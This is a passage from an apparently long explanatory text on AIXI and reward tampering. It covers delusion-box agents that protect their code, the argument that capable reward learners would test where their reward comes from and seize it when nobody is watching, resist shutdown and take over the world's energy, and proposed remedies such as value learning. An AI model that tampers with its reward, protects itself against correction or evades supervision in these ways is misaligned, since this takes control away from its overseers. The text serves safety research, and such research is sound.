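Nothing in the world can change how the agents discussed so far choose their actions. Ring and Orseau next consider agents whose code is stored in the world, where the environment can read and overwrite it. A separate, infinitely fast computer runs whatever code is stored there, so an agent can lose its ability to choose good actions if the environment overwrites its code.

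They compare the reward agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically in the following special case:

- The code is always either the agent's original code or that of a "simpleton", which takes the same action forever and makes the box report a reward of 0.
- Using the box doesn't stop the agent from receiving full information about the world.
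- The agent already knows how its environment works.

While its original code is running, the best reward agent always sets the box to give a reward of 1. If the simpleton's code replaces the original, the reward is 0. The agent's reward is therefore 1 exactly when its original code is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. Because both agents look equally far ahead, they make the same choices.

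Ring and Orseau agree with Hutter that survival is important to an agent that can alter its own reward input. Hutter expected the danger to its survival to keep AIXI from hacking its reward, but in Ring and Orseau's model, the agent hacks its reward and then protects its code so that the hacked reward continues. Using the model's delusion box never puts the agent's code at risk, so the model doesn't refute Hutter about hacks that are dangerous in themselves.

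The result depends on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton made the box report 1 forever instead of 0, the reward agent would get the same total whether or not something overwrote its own code, so it would have no reason to protect itself. The survival agent still would. Ring and Orseau nonetheless think their special case has a more general meaning, and that real agents could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would eventually behave like one that knows its environment, but they prove neither extension.

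The other agents also have reason to protect their code. The prediction agent needs information about the world to avoid danger, but letting in that information causes prediction errors. The goal agent might first find a safe place to use the box, or pursue its goal in the world if that is safe enough. The knowledge agent protects its code so that it can go on learning. Ring and Orseau argue that it is not just a survival agent, because keeping its code intact doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything.

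Nothing in the AIXIjs agent's maze could take away the modified rewards, so once the agent had them it was indifferent between all its actions. If another tile had restored the original sensors, the agent would have had a strong reason to avoid it. The next section considers what this incentive could mean for people who can switch a reward off.

### What AIXI can and cannot represent about itself

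One objection is that AIXI doesn't know it is part of the world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare agents like AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. If AIXI treats itself as outside the world in this way, it is unclear how it could plan to tamper with itself.

AIXI can predict the results of wireheading because the sensor and the cable that carries the reward both belong to the environment it models. "If I put tape over this sensor, I will receive 1 in every cycle" is a prediction about percepts, and AIXI's hypotheses include programs that make it. The delusion box also changes only what the agent receives, so Ring and Orseau's first argument applies to AIXI without any change to its definition.

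AIXI can learn that there is a computer in the room and predict what it looks like when someone opens it. But it cannot represent the possibility that damage to this computer, which carries out its calculation, would change how AIXI chooses its actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as an agent that assumes its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

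Critics often illustrate the problem by imagining that AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer. In *The Problem with AIXI*, an imagined dialogue between a critic and a defender of AIXI, the critic says that AIXI would probably expect to go on perceiving the room. If it had learned about its camera, it might even expect a better view with the lens out of the way.

The defender suggests punishing AIXI with lower rewards whenever it starts to lift an anvil or approaches a cliff. The critic replies that this teaches AIXI what the programmers consider dangerous, which may not include every real danger. AIXI might also suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff and accept a small punishment to find out. It might notice that the punishments come only when someone is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there.

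Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop predicting percepts at some point, so the critic goes too far in claiming that AIXI cannot expect its percepts to end. Martin and colleagues showed that AIXI treats the missing probability like a permanent reward of zero. AIXI could therefore avoid the anvil if it gave enough weight to hypotheses that stop when the anvil falls, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it will. Programs that predict such an ending need an extra rule that AIXI's experience has never confirmed, so they tend to be longer and have less weight.

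A small change to AIXI removes part of the difficulty. Hutter's formula determines what AIXI does after any history that its own choices could produce, but leaves open what it should do after actions it would never have chosen. Suppose engineers hold a magnet to AIXI's computer, and its robot arm moves left when the undisturbed calculation would have moved it right. If AIXI accepts "left" as its own past action, it will carry on as if someone else had briefly taken over the controls, and will learn nothing about its hardware.

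AIXI could instead ignore the record of its actions and recalculate what it would have chosen in each past cycle. It would then find that it had chosen to move the arm right but had seen it move left. "When a magnet touches that part, my choices don't control the arm" is a statement about the environment, so AIXI's hypotheses can include it. After enough harmless interference, AIXI could infer that an anvil would permanently stop its choices from controlling the arm and might leave it with zero reward. It would then avoid the anvil without representing the computer as the thing that makes its choices.

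This can work only if AIXI can observe its own movements and engineers give it suitable experience before it comes near an anvil. AIXI must also recalculate its past choices exactly. A practical approximation might reach a different answer the second time only because it had more computing power, and mistake its own earlier errors for interference.

Other researchers have tried to include the agent in its own model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which uses a single mixture to predict both its percepts and its own actions. They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, this mixture can fail to learn even an environment that returns each action as the reward. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this for all deterministic computable environments. It is unknown whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever cause the failure.

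Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, which extends AIXI's hypotheses with an oracle so that they can include agents like itself. But this agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

These changes affect how AIXI can model itself, but its objective is still reward. Suppose the original AIXI controls a robot and is trying to reach a reward cable inside its own computer. It might cut through the power supply on the way, because it doesn't model its choices as depending on the power supply. A version with an accurate model of its hardware would leave the power supply intact and then rewire the reward cable.

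## The argument that capable reward learners seize the source of their reward

Ring and Orseau's agent uses the delusion box once it thinks the box is probable enough, but they don't explain why an agent that has only received honest rewards would suspect that one exists. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a capable agent would think of the possibility itself, test it, and then try to take control of everything that could interfere with its reward. The argument covers capable reward learners in general, including AIXI, and depends on six assumptions. Cohen explains them in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

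### A box that is always right

In the thought experiment, the designers have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

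The boat-racing agent exploited a flaw in its reward rule, but here the rule has no flaw. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this reason. It suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully, but even a perfectly specified reward has to reach the agent through some physical device, which the agent can interfere with.

Two hypotheses fit all of the agent's past rewards equally well. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen takes the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content, which asks why a thought is about a distant object rather than the nearer signals that carry information about it. Other hypotheses are possible, such as reward being the number that travels down the wire behind the camera, but two are enough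 for the argument.

### How AIXI would weigh the two hypotheses

Suppose the shortest program for the distal hypothesis takes 5,000 bits, nearly all of which describe the room, the box and the people nearby. The proximal program takes 5,010, because it also has to specify what happens when something blocks the camera's view. These lengths are made up, but they show how the universal mixture works. After any history *h* in which the camera has always seen what the box displayed, the ratio of the two weights is

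$$\frac{w(\text{distal}\mid h)}{w(\text{proximal}\mid h)}=\frac{2^{-5000}}{2^{-5010}}=2^{10}=1024$$

AIXI drops a program only when the program predicts a wrong percept. Honest rewards can therefore rule out many other hypotheses, but they can never separate these two, which make the same prediction in every honest cycle. The ratio stays at 1,024 even after a billion honest cycles.

The ratio depends on which universal machine defines the program lengths. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites theorems showing that changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. This does little harm to prediction, because the number of errors also changes only by a constant. But the constant could easily exceed ten bits, which might make the proximal program the shorter one. Honest reward would not correct for the choice of machine, because neither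 program makes an error.

Designers could try to separate the hypotheses during training by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera and pressing a button that means "this is not your real reward". Cohen replies that a slightly amended proximal hypothesis would still fit the evidence: reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. The amendment makes the program longer, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough moves of this kind could make the agent ignore the proximal hypothesis. If each exception added 10 bits, ten exceptions would make the hypothesis 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. But an agent could cover many exceptions with one general rule, such as "what the camera sees, unless people have said it doesn't count", so the penalty might soon stop growing.

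### The sheet of paper

The agent can settle the question by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the distal hypothesis is false.

Suppose honest work brings an average reward of 0.6 per cycle, and the agent writes a 1 on the paper as a test. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.4 in that cycle and in every later one, as long as nobody takes the paper away. Suppose also that if the distal hypothesis is true, the agent loses one cycle's reward because it stopped working. When the proximal program is *d* bits longer than the distal one, the test is worthwhile if more than 1.5 × 2*ᵈ* cycles remain.

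| Extra length of the proximal program | Odds against it | Cycles left for the test to be worthwhile | Time at one cycle per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 1,537 | 26 minutes |
| 20 bits | About a million to 1 | About 1.6 million | 18 days |
| 100 bits | About 10³⁰ to 1 | About 2 × 10³⁰ | Far longer than the age of the universe |

An agent with a long life ahead of it should therefore test even a hypothesis it considers very improbable, though not one with odds of 10³⁰ to 1 against it. Discounting greatly narrows the range of hypotheses worth testing. With γ at 0.99, all future rewards together are worth at most 100 cycles of full reward, so the test is worthwhile only if the proximal program is no more than 6 bits longer.

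In the thought experiment, the reward comes through the camera, so the agent receives the number on the paper. It then discards the distal hypothesis and acts to maximize the number the camera sees. The agent might not need to run the test, because a smudge on the lens that turns a 3 into an 8 would give it the same evidence.

### Six assumptions

As Cohen presents them in the interview, the assumptions are roughly these:

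1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with a strong bias toward the distal hypothesis over the proximal one.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. With a rich enough range of actions, taking over the world is probably possible.
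6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the agent tampering with its reward, and the other two lead to people losing control of it.

Cohen supports the assumption about forming hypotheses with the case of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do very well, it has to guess within the first few rounds what earns points, test its guesses, and use the remaining rounds to score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues more simply that people can see how tampering would bring reward, so nothing in principle prevents an advanced system that maximizes reward from seeing it too. The main objection is that many systems do their job without any idea of where reward comes from. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but not for an agent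 that has to work out new tasks. AIXI satisfies the assumption by definition, since its hypotheses include every program.

AIXI also plans rationally by definition, accounting for the value of information, as it did with the two levers. Cohen warns that other agents need not plan this way, and has designed one that doesn't. It assumes the worst of any action whose results it cannot confidently predict, so it would not run tests with the camera. Cohen still expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do run such tests, unless their designers make a special effort to prevent it.

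The assumption about bias probably fails for a program that only plays chess. "Winning brings reward" is a very short hypothesis, while the proximal hypothesis has to include a planet, a computer that simulates a chessboard, and some way for pawn moves to affect that computer. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that does useful work among people and machines. Such an agent needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds only a few bits. This argument is reasonable for agents that prefer short programs, but much weaker for trained neural networks, because nobody can infer their biases from program lengths.

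Cohen says that when the bias is overwhelming, "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" mean the same thing. The two claims are nearly equivalent, because an agent that would never think to test the difference behaves like one that values winning. But AIXI gives every hypothesis some weight, so one could still distinguish it from an agent that values winning by reversing the chess rewards.

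Cohen considers the cost assumption very likely to hold, because a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. But the calculation above left out the possibility that someone notices the paper and switches the agent off. Suppose this would end all reward. If the two hypotheses are equally probable, the agent expects an average reward of 0.8 per cycle after a successful test and 0.6 without one, so it should accept a shutdown risk of up to 25 percent. If the proximal program is 10 bits longer, the agent should accept a risk of at most about 1 in 1,500. Close supervision can therefore deter a test, and less supervision is needed if the agent is biased toward the distal hypothesis. But supervision stops working once the agent finds a test that nobody would notice.

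AIXI itself can violate the cost assumption. Under the dogmatic prior described earlier, it would expect the test to lose it a great deal of reward, unless the policy that the prior makes it follow already included holding up the paper.

### From the camera to the world's energy

An agent that controls what its camera sees could tape a 1 to the lens and do nothing else. Cohen thinks this would be a poor plan, because people would notice that the agent had stopped working and turn it off. An agent that hacks its own computer and fixes the reward in memory at the maximum would face the same problem. To collect full reward for a long time, it also has to stop anyone from undoing the change.

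Once people can no longer interfere, other risks to the camera remain, such as a comet. Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise its chance of getting full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure means getting no reward at all, the improvement is worth 0.9 years of full reward, so the agent would give up almost eleven months of reward to get it. People usually stop taking precautions well before this point because they want the resources for other things, but the agent has no other use for them.

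In an article that The Decoder republished in 2022, Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would compete with people "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". People need some of that energy to grow food, but the agent would use all of it to protect its camera. It would be no more hostile to people than AIXI was to the crops below the reservoir. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter review arguments that AIXI in particular would seek unlimited power, including power over people, so that it could intervene in its own reward.

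Cohen grants that an agent might seek power for reasons other than tampering. An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might do so to keep the number on the box high. With a magic box, this would be good by definition, since the number can stay high only if the world is good. If the reward were instead a person's report of their satisfaction, seizing power might lower it. The proximal hypothesis is dangerous because an agent convinced of it can get high reward without anyone being satisfied.

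The more reward an agent already receives, the less reason it has to risk seizing the source. Suppose it receives an average reward of *r* per cycle for honest work, and that a failed attempt brings zero reward forever while a successful one brings 1 per cycle. It should try only if its chance of success is greater than *r*. At *r* = 0.99, for example, it needs a better than 99 percent chance. Designers can therefore make a rash attempt less attractive by giving high rewards for honest work. This doesn't protect them from an agent that can wait until success is nearly certain, and the agent also has to allow for the chance that they will stop giving those rewards.

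Cohen uses the last two assumptions to argue that a rich enough range of actions probably includes some way to take over, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find it. In the interview, one of the hosts objects that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Those failures are evidence about human abilities, and Cohen's argument concerns far more capable agents. But they do show that the assumption that a takeover is possible needs more support than the fact that nobody has ruled it out. Designers can also limit the agent's actions. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent in a room with the only person who can read its output, and having it care only about reward it receives before that person leaves.

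The assumption about contests is nearly true by definition if "advanced" means better at achieving one's goals. But people could have other AI systems on their side. Cohen replies that if those systems are reward learners too, the most advanced agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. Two evenly matched agents would also do better to cooperate than to fight, since a single defense against comets would protect both.

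This reply assumes the offer is credible. The strongest agent values only its own reward, so once it has won, it will keep its promise only if it has bound itself in advance. Cohen imagines it offering to run a program that carries out the deal, but the weaker systems would have to be able to check what the program does. If they can't, they may be better off reporting the offer to people who already reward them well.

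Cohen considers the outcome likely in practice, but says sufficiently advanced agents could be as much as 80 years away. Cohen and Hutter suggest that legislators could ban agents that plan over the long term, using extensive computation, in environments that include people. They also invite researchers to design advanced agents that violate one of the argument's assumptions.

### Reward as a signal

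AIXI Labs is a safety organization that studies variants of AIXI to make claims about real AI systems. Cole Wyeth and colleagues announced it in a post on July 22, 2026, invoking the belief that reinforcement learners with long horizons converge on some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. A commenter objected that AIXI solves a different problem from the one advanced AI has to solve, and used the 2022 argument as the main example.

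The commenter argues that people send rewards to elicit some behavior. Designers can forget this in a simple computer game with an agent too weak to cheat, because they want the agent to maximize the score. In more complicated settings, maximizing reward differs from doing what the designers want. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne show that no schedule of rewards will get the intended behavior from their learners. The commenter finds this unsurprising, because "those learners essentially ignore the signal that you're trying to send". Assuming a magic box makes no difference, since such a learner would ignore what the box's number means, however accurate it was.

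A learner that treats reward as a message would respond differently to the sheet of paper. Suppose it considers it equally likely that people want a garden watered or left dry. If it waters the garden, people send a 1 with probability 0.9 if they wanted it watered and 0.1 if they wanted it dry. Receiving a 1 after watering therefore raises the probability that they want it watered to 0.9. If the learner instead holds up a 1 on a sheet of paper, the probability stays at 0.5, because the 1 would have arrived whichever they wanted. This learner gains no information by forging the signal, so it has a reason to keep the camera clear, whereas AIXI counts a forged 1 the same as a real one.

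*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, describes the reward signal in reinforcement learning as "meant to express our satisfaction with an artificial agent". But they claim that an algorithm that maximizes this signal is not bound by what people meant by it. The commenter agrees with them on this point.

The dispute is over assumption 3, which concerns bias. A learner that treats reward as evidence of what people want initially gives little or no weight to the idea that the number at the camera is what matters. In Cohen's terms, it has an enormous bias toward the distal hypothesis. Cohen and the commenter could both accept that a learner with this bias would leave the camera alone and that one without it might not. They disagree about which kind people will build. Cohen thinks the bias is unlikely to arise by default in a general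 agent. The commenter thinks useful systems need something like it, because a system that ignores what people are trying to tell it does not do what they want.

The objection doesn't affect the conclusion about AIXI, whose formula adds up the numbers it receives, but it does weaken the case for extending that conclusion to every capable system that learns from feedback. The commenter argues that developers have already settled on methods that partly solve the signaling problem by training a model on a large body of data first, then rewarding it over short episodes through a fairly secure channel. Short episodes are relatively easy to judge, and the shared data may make it easier to predict how the model will generalize. The commenter grants that developers may move on to longer tasks, but expects them to do so only where the signal still works.

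### When the agent infers the goal from behavior

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne anticipated part of this objection. Their paper also covers assistance games, in which an agent tries to achieve what a person wants but must infer this from the person's behavior. In the interview, Cohen describes the same difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers a goal from recorded human actions and then pursues it.

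Two hypotheses could again explain the recorded human actions. On the distal one, people acted to bring about things that are good for them. On the proximal one, they acted so that human-like actions would be entered into the machine that houses the agent. Every recorded action had both results. An agent that adopted the proximal goal would take over the machine and make sure that human-like actions kept being entered. Cohen adds that the agent would have a similar incentive to test the hypotheses, though the test would be different.

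One of the commenter's two complaints about the paper's treatment of assistance games is that it relies on a "zeroth order" approximation of how sophisticated the human's signals are. The paper takes learning ability to its theoretical limit but keeps the agent's communication with the person as crude as possible. A person who could talk to the agent would say that the recordings are not the goal. Cohen could answer as with the button, by adding an exception to the proximal hypothesis. But each exception makes that hypothesis longer, and a few dozen extra bits are enough to make it negligible to an agent that prefers short programs.

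The commenter also objects that an agent can know that its observations reach it through hardware and still learn what people value. For example, a person who knows that a friend's voice arrives over the phone as electrical signals doesn't conclude that the friend wants electrical signals. The paper ranks hypotheses about the person's goal by a rough analogy with AIXI, but the commenter sees no reason to follow AIXI here, because it was never a solution to assistance games.

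This second complaint is stronger. In the original thought experiment, the sheet of paper is decisive because the agent receives the reward and can see which hypothesis predicted it. An agent in an assistance game never receives a number that *is* its goal, so covering the camera would not show that the distal hypothesis is false. The proximal hypothesis also has to specify what counts as a human-like action, and the shortest way to do that may be to describe what people want, which the distal hypothesis already does. Cohen concedes that such an agent might find the proximal hypothesis somewhat less plausible from the start.

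Nobody had replied to the objection in the thread by mid-September 2026. AIXI Labs' post describes the central problem in similar terms, as how to teach an agent to act on people's behalf without corrupting the teaching. Elsewhere in the thread, someone who appears to speak for AIXI Labs wrote that the organization would, if anything, argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

The commenter also said the evidence would be more persuasive if it came from a series of agents, each better than the last at working out what people want, in which the final one suddenly became as insensitive to the signal as AIXI. Ideally, the series would begin with agents like today's, trained on short episodes, and later agents would have gradually longer horizons.

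## Replacing reward with another objective

AIXI forges its reward because it maximizes reward. Researchers have designed agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but maximize something else, and one that still maximizes reward but limits how far into the future it counts that reward. The value of each design depends on whether the agent still gains by controlling its own inputs, and on how far its new objective is from what its designers want.

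### Utility over histories

The smallest change is to replace the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a utility function. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a post that proposed this, compares AIXI's reward to bars on a screen, whose height AIXI maximizes without being able to connect them to anything in the world. A utility function *u* instead takes in the whole history and returns a score.

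Wyeth and Hutter made this rigorous in December 2025. One of their reasons was the argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards people chose to give it. The value of a policy π becomes

$$V_u(\pi)=\int u(h)\,dP^{\pi}(h)$$

where *P*^π gives the probability, according to the universal mixture, of each history *h* if the agent follows π. The integral is an average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Discounted reward is one possible choice of *u*, so ordinary AIXI is a special case. In general the environment hypotheses need not predict any rewards, only observations.

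The average can also include histories that end early. If the designers interpret an early end as the agent's death, they must assign a value to each shortened history, whereas AIXI always counts death as zero reward.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9, and pressing at step 1,000 is worth 0.999. Pressing one step later is always worth more, so no pressing time is best, and an agent that never stops waiting gets 0.

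Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring *u* to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of any infinite history determines its utility to any desired precision. Discounted reward is continuous because distant rewards hardly count. The button example violates the requirement because waiting forever is worth 0, but after any finite wait the agent could still achieve a utility close to 1. If *u* is continuous, a best policy always exists.

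The condition also excludes some goals that people would find natural, such as "find a cure eventually, no matter when". An agent with that goal might do well by starting at once, but the theorem doesn't cover it. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) gives a similar example and a way to handle utility functions that aren't continuous. The agent picks a tiny margin at the start, finds a policy within that margin of the best achievable utility, and never reconsiders. With a margin of 0.01, it would press the button at step 100 or later.

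Whether the agent benefits from controlling its inputs depends on its utility function, *u*. Ring and Orseau's goal agent used the delusion box because its utility function depended only on observations. A history also contains actions, so the designers could give a low score to any history in which the agent covers its camera. Mennen objects that the agent would exploit any flaw in these scoring rules, so they would have to be perfect. For example, if the rules penalized covering the camera with tape but not fogging it with steam, the cleaning robot would go back to the laundry closet.

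### Utility over the modeled world

Mennen's alternative is to score what happens in the world instead of what the agent sees. In AIXI's formula, the sum of rewards stands outside the last sum, the one over programs. It can stand there because all the programs in that sum predict the same percepts, and therefore the same rewards. Mennen moves it inside and replaces it with a utility function that takes in the program itself:

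$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\ \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1..o_m}u(q,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Two programs that predict the same camera image can now have different utilities. Suppose the robot could tape a photograph of a clean floor over its lens. Its history would include the taping, so nearly all the weight would be on programs in which the actual floor is still dirty. If those programs have 99 percent of the weight, and a clean floor has utility 1 and a dirty one 0, taping has an expected utility of 0.01. If cleaning succeeds 95 percent of the time, its expected utility is 0.95.

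Mennen assumes that utilities are bounded because the sum might not converge if they weren't. For example, if one matching program of each length ℓ had a utility of 4^ℓ, the program of length ℓ would contribute 4^ℓ × 2^−ℓ = 2^ℓ, and the total would be infinite.

Hibbard reached a similar design by thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and it was this belief about them that mattered to him. He had no wish to be deceived about how they were. An agent of this kind works in two steps. It first finds the single most probable model *q* of its environment, and then computes utility from the model's internal states *z*:

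$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z)$$

The result is still a utility function over histories, but the agent now uses its own model to judge how much each observation counts as evidence, so nobody has to list the forgeries in advance. Hibbard later added that the function must take the entire history as input at every step, because the agent learns its model from the entire history. A better model can therefore change how the agent scores much earlier events.

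In Hibbard's main example, the world consists of three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is on if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was on, except that 1 percent of the time it is reversed. A display shows the agent *s* and *v* but not *r*. The agent scores 1 whenever it names the current value of *r*. It can also make the display show anything, which serves as a delusion box.

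Hibbard proves that the agent leaves the display alone. As long as the display is accurate, the agent always knows *r*, because it saw that value one step earlier, as *s*. If it forged the display, it would have to calculate *r* from the last real values it saw, and the random reversals would make that calculation less reliable with each step. By the tenth step it would be right about 95 percent of the time, and by the hundredth only about 66 percent.

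This protection comes from the agent's need for information. In a world without randomness, an agent that had learned the rules could predict everything and would neither gain nor lose anything by blinding itself. Hibbard presents the design through examples and doesn't claim a proof for a broad class of agents.

Everitt and Hutter point out a gap in the general argument. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so a utility function over world states can score the number a sensor reports. An agent with that function would tamper with the sensor as readily as AIXI would. They prove that the incentive to tamper disappears if the function ignores the sensors, and that it is weak if the sensors affect utility only slightly.

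### Finding the chessboard in a program

The greater difficulty is writing the utility function. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which can represent the same thing in different ways. One program that predicts a chess camera's images might store the board as an eight-by-eight grid, another might store only the list of moves, and a third might simulate atoms. Mennen writes that the utility function only has to compute everything that happens in a program and decide how desirable it is. For the goal "win at chess", the function would have to recognize checkmate in the grid, the list, the atoms, and every other description a program could use.

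Programs also gain weight by predicting percepts, which doesn't guarantee that they represent what people value. Two programs can predict every observation equally well even if only one of them includes people on the far side of a wall. The agent's percepts can't show which program is right as long as those people stay out of sight. Even the best program may be wrong about them, because AIXI is uncomputable and a world that contained it would match none of its hypotheses exactly. The agent would then be applying its objective to approximations selected for predicting percepts rather than for representing what people value.

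Hibbard avoids part of this by using one model at a time and by assuming that the designers know something about the world. In his account, designers who know the world completely, as with chess, can program both the model and the utility function. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a model-based utility function. They know the physical world partly, so they can write specifications, such as names, photographs, recordings or mathematical descriptions, for the agent to match against the model it learns.

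One of his examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find things in its model that fit "John Smith" and "healthy". The match can fail because nothing fits or because several things do. It seems worse that the specification may fit something the designers didn't mean, such as John Smith's medical records. An agent that maximizes healthy records is again maximizing a measurement.

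Hibbard answers that using reward involves the same kind of hidden assumption, because designers must already know that the environment will accurately signal what the agent should be doing. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks reward requires no knowledge of the world, but it doesn't make the matching any easier.

### Learning what people want

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a gap between the goals people find desirable and attempts to specify them in simple formal terms. An extraordinarily capable machine finds shortcuts its programmers never considered, so it would need detailed information about what people value to do even simple tasks safely. Since nobody can write all of this down, several designs have the agent learn it.

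Dewey's value learner starts with probabilities for many utility functions and updates them on its history. Its value for an action is

$$V(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

For each possible future, the agent estimates how probable each utility function would be if that future came about, then scores the future by the probability-weighted average of the utilities they assign it. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a customer's sandwich to their workplace or their home.

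Suppose the drone thinks the customer is equally likely to want the package at home or at work. A correct delivery has utility 1 at home and 0.6 at the more distant workplace, and a wrong delivery has utility 0. Guessing "home" has an expected utility of 0.5. If the drone reads the customer's calendar first, it will know where to go, and its expected utility rises to 0.8. A reward maximizer would read the calendar only to earn more reward, while this drone reads it to learn which outcome to bring about.

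But the drone might also be able to edit the calendar. If it writes "home", and its learning rule treats calendar entries as true, it becomes certain that the customer is at home and expects a utility of 1. The drone ends up with an easier goal by forging the evidence about its goal, without needing to forge a reward.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents have this incentive and constructs an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. Everitt and Hutter draw on his principle of conservation of expected ethics, which requires that an agent's actions not be expected to shift its beliefs about values in any particular direction. Before reading the calendar, the drone gives "home" a probability of one half. Reading it will move the probability to 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the average is still one half. Editing it always moves the probability to 1, which violates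 the principle.

An ideal reasoner would satisfy the principle automatically. The drone's history records that it wrote the entry itself, so the entry carries no information about the customer, and the probability should stay at one half. Dewey's formula permits this result, but it also permits the naive rule, because the designers supply *P*(*u* | *h*) and the agent has no independent standard for judging their rule mistaken.

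The evidence can also be people's behavior, as in inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games. Suppose customers who want lunch at home leave the office at noon 90 percent of the time, while those who want lunch at work leave 30 percent of the time. When this customer leaves at noon, the probability that they want lunch at home rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

The designers have to supply the 90 and 30 percent figures, or a way to learn them. If customers leave for meetings equally often whichever lunch they want, the agent should not have changed its probability when the customer left. People also forget things, give in to habits and make mistakes, and an agent that treats every action as a deliberate choice will conclude that they wanted the results.

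Everitt and Hutter describe a related method called apprenticeship learning. In one version, the agent can ask a person what to do, so the drone would receive a recommendation instead of watching what the customer does. They expect the manipulation problem in both methods, because any signal about values gives the agent a reason to tamper with the signal if it can then learn a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

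### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter's proposal, value reinforcement learning, keeps the reward signal and treats it as evidence about the true utility function. In their model, a person with that utility function looks at the state of the world and sends that state's utility as a reward. The agent may receive a different number if it has tampered with its sensor.

It has two sets of beliefs. *B* covers which state an action leads to and which reward will actually arrive there, tampering included. *C* covers which utility function is the true one, and therefore which reward an honest signal would carry. An action has the value

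$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r),\qquad \bar u(s,r)=\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

Here *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) is the probability of utility function *u* after the agent receives reward *r* in state *s*, and *ū*(*s*, *r*) is the average utility of the state under those probabilities. The agent treats the reward as the state's true utility, so it rules out every utility function that does not assign exactly *r* to *s*. The average is then *r*, and the formula reduces to expected reward. An agent that uses reward to learn a utility function and does nothing else therefore behaves exactly like the reward maximizer it was meant to replace.

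The remedy is a constraint on actions. The agent may take an action only if, for every state it could lead to and every reward *r*,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

In other words, the rewards that the agent expects to receive must be just as probable as the rewards it would expect from an honest signal. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the value becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

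Reward has dropped out. The agent scores states by what it currently believes about the utility function, and gains nothing by changing the evidence.

Their chess example illustrates both formulas. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which gives losing a value of −1, and 1/3 to a false one, which gives losing a value of 1. Both utility functions give the neutral position a value of 0.

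| Action | Value without the constraint | Allowed under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, leave the sensor alone | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, leave the sensor alone | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, and fix the sensor at 1 | 1 | No |

Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. Only the false utility function assigns 1 to a loss, so the agent becomes certain that this function is the true one and rates the result as perfect. The constraint forbids this because the agent expects a reward of 1 with certainty, while an untampered signal would give 1 only a third of the time. The agent then chooses the neutral position.

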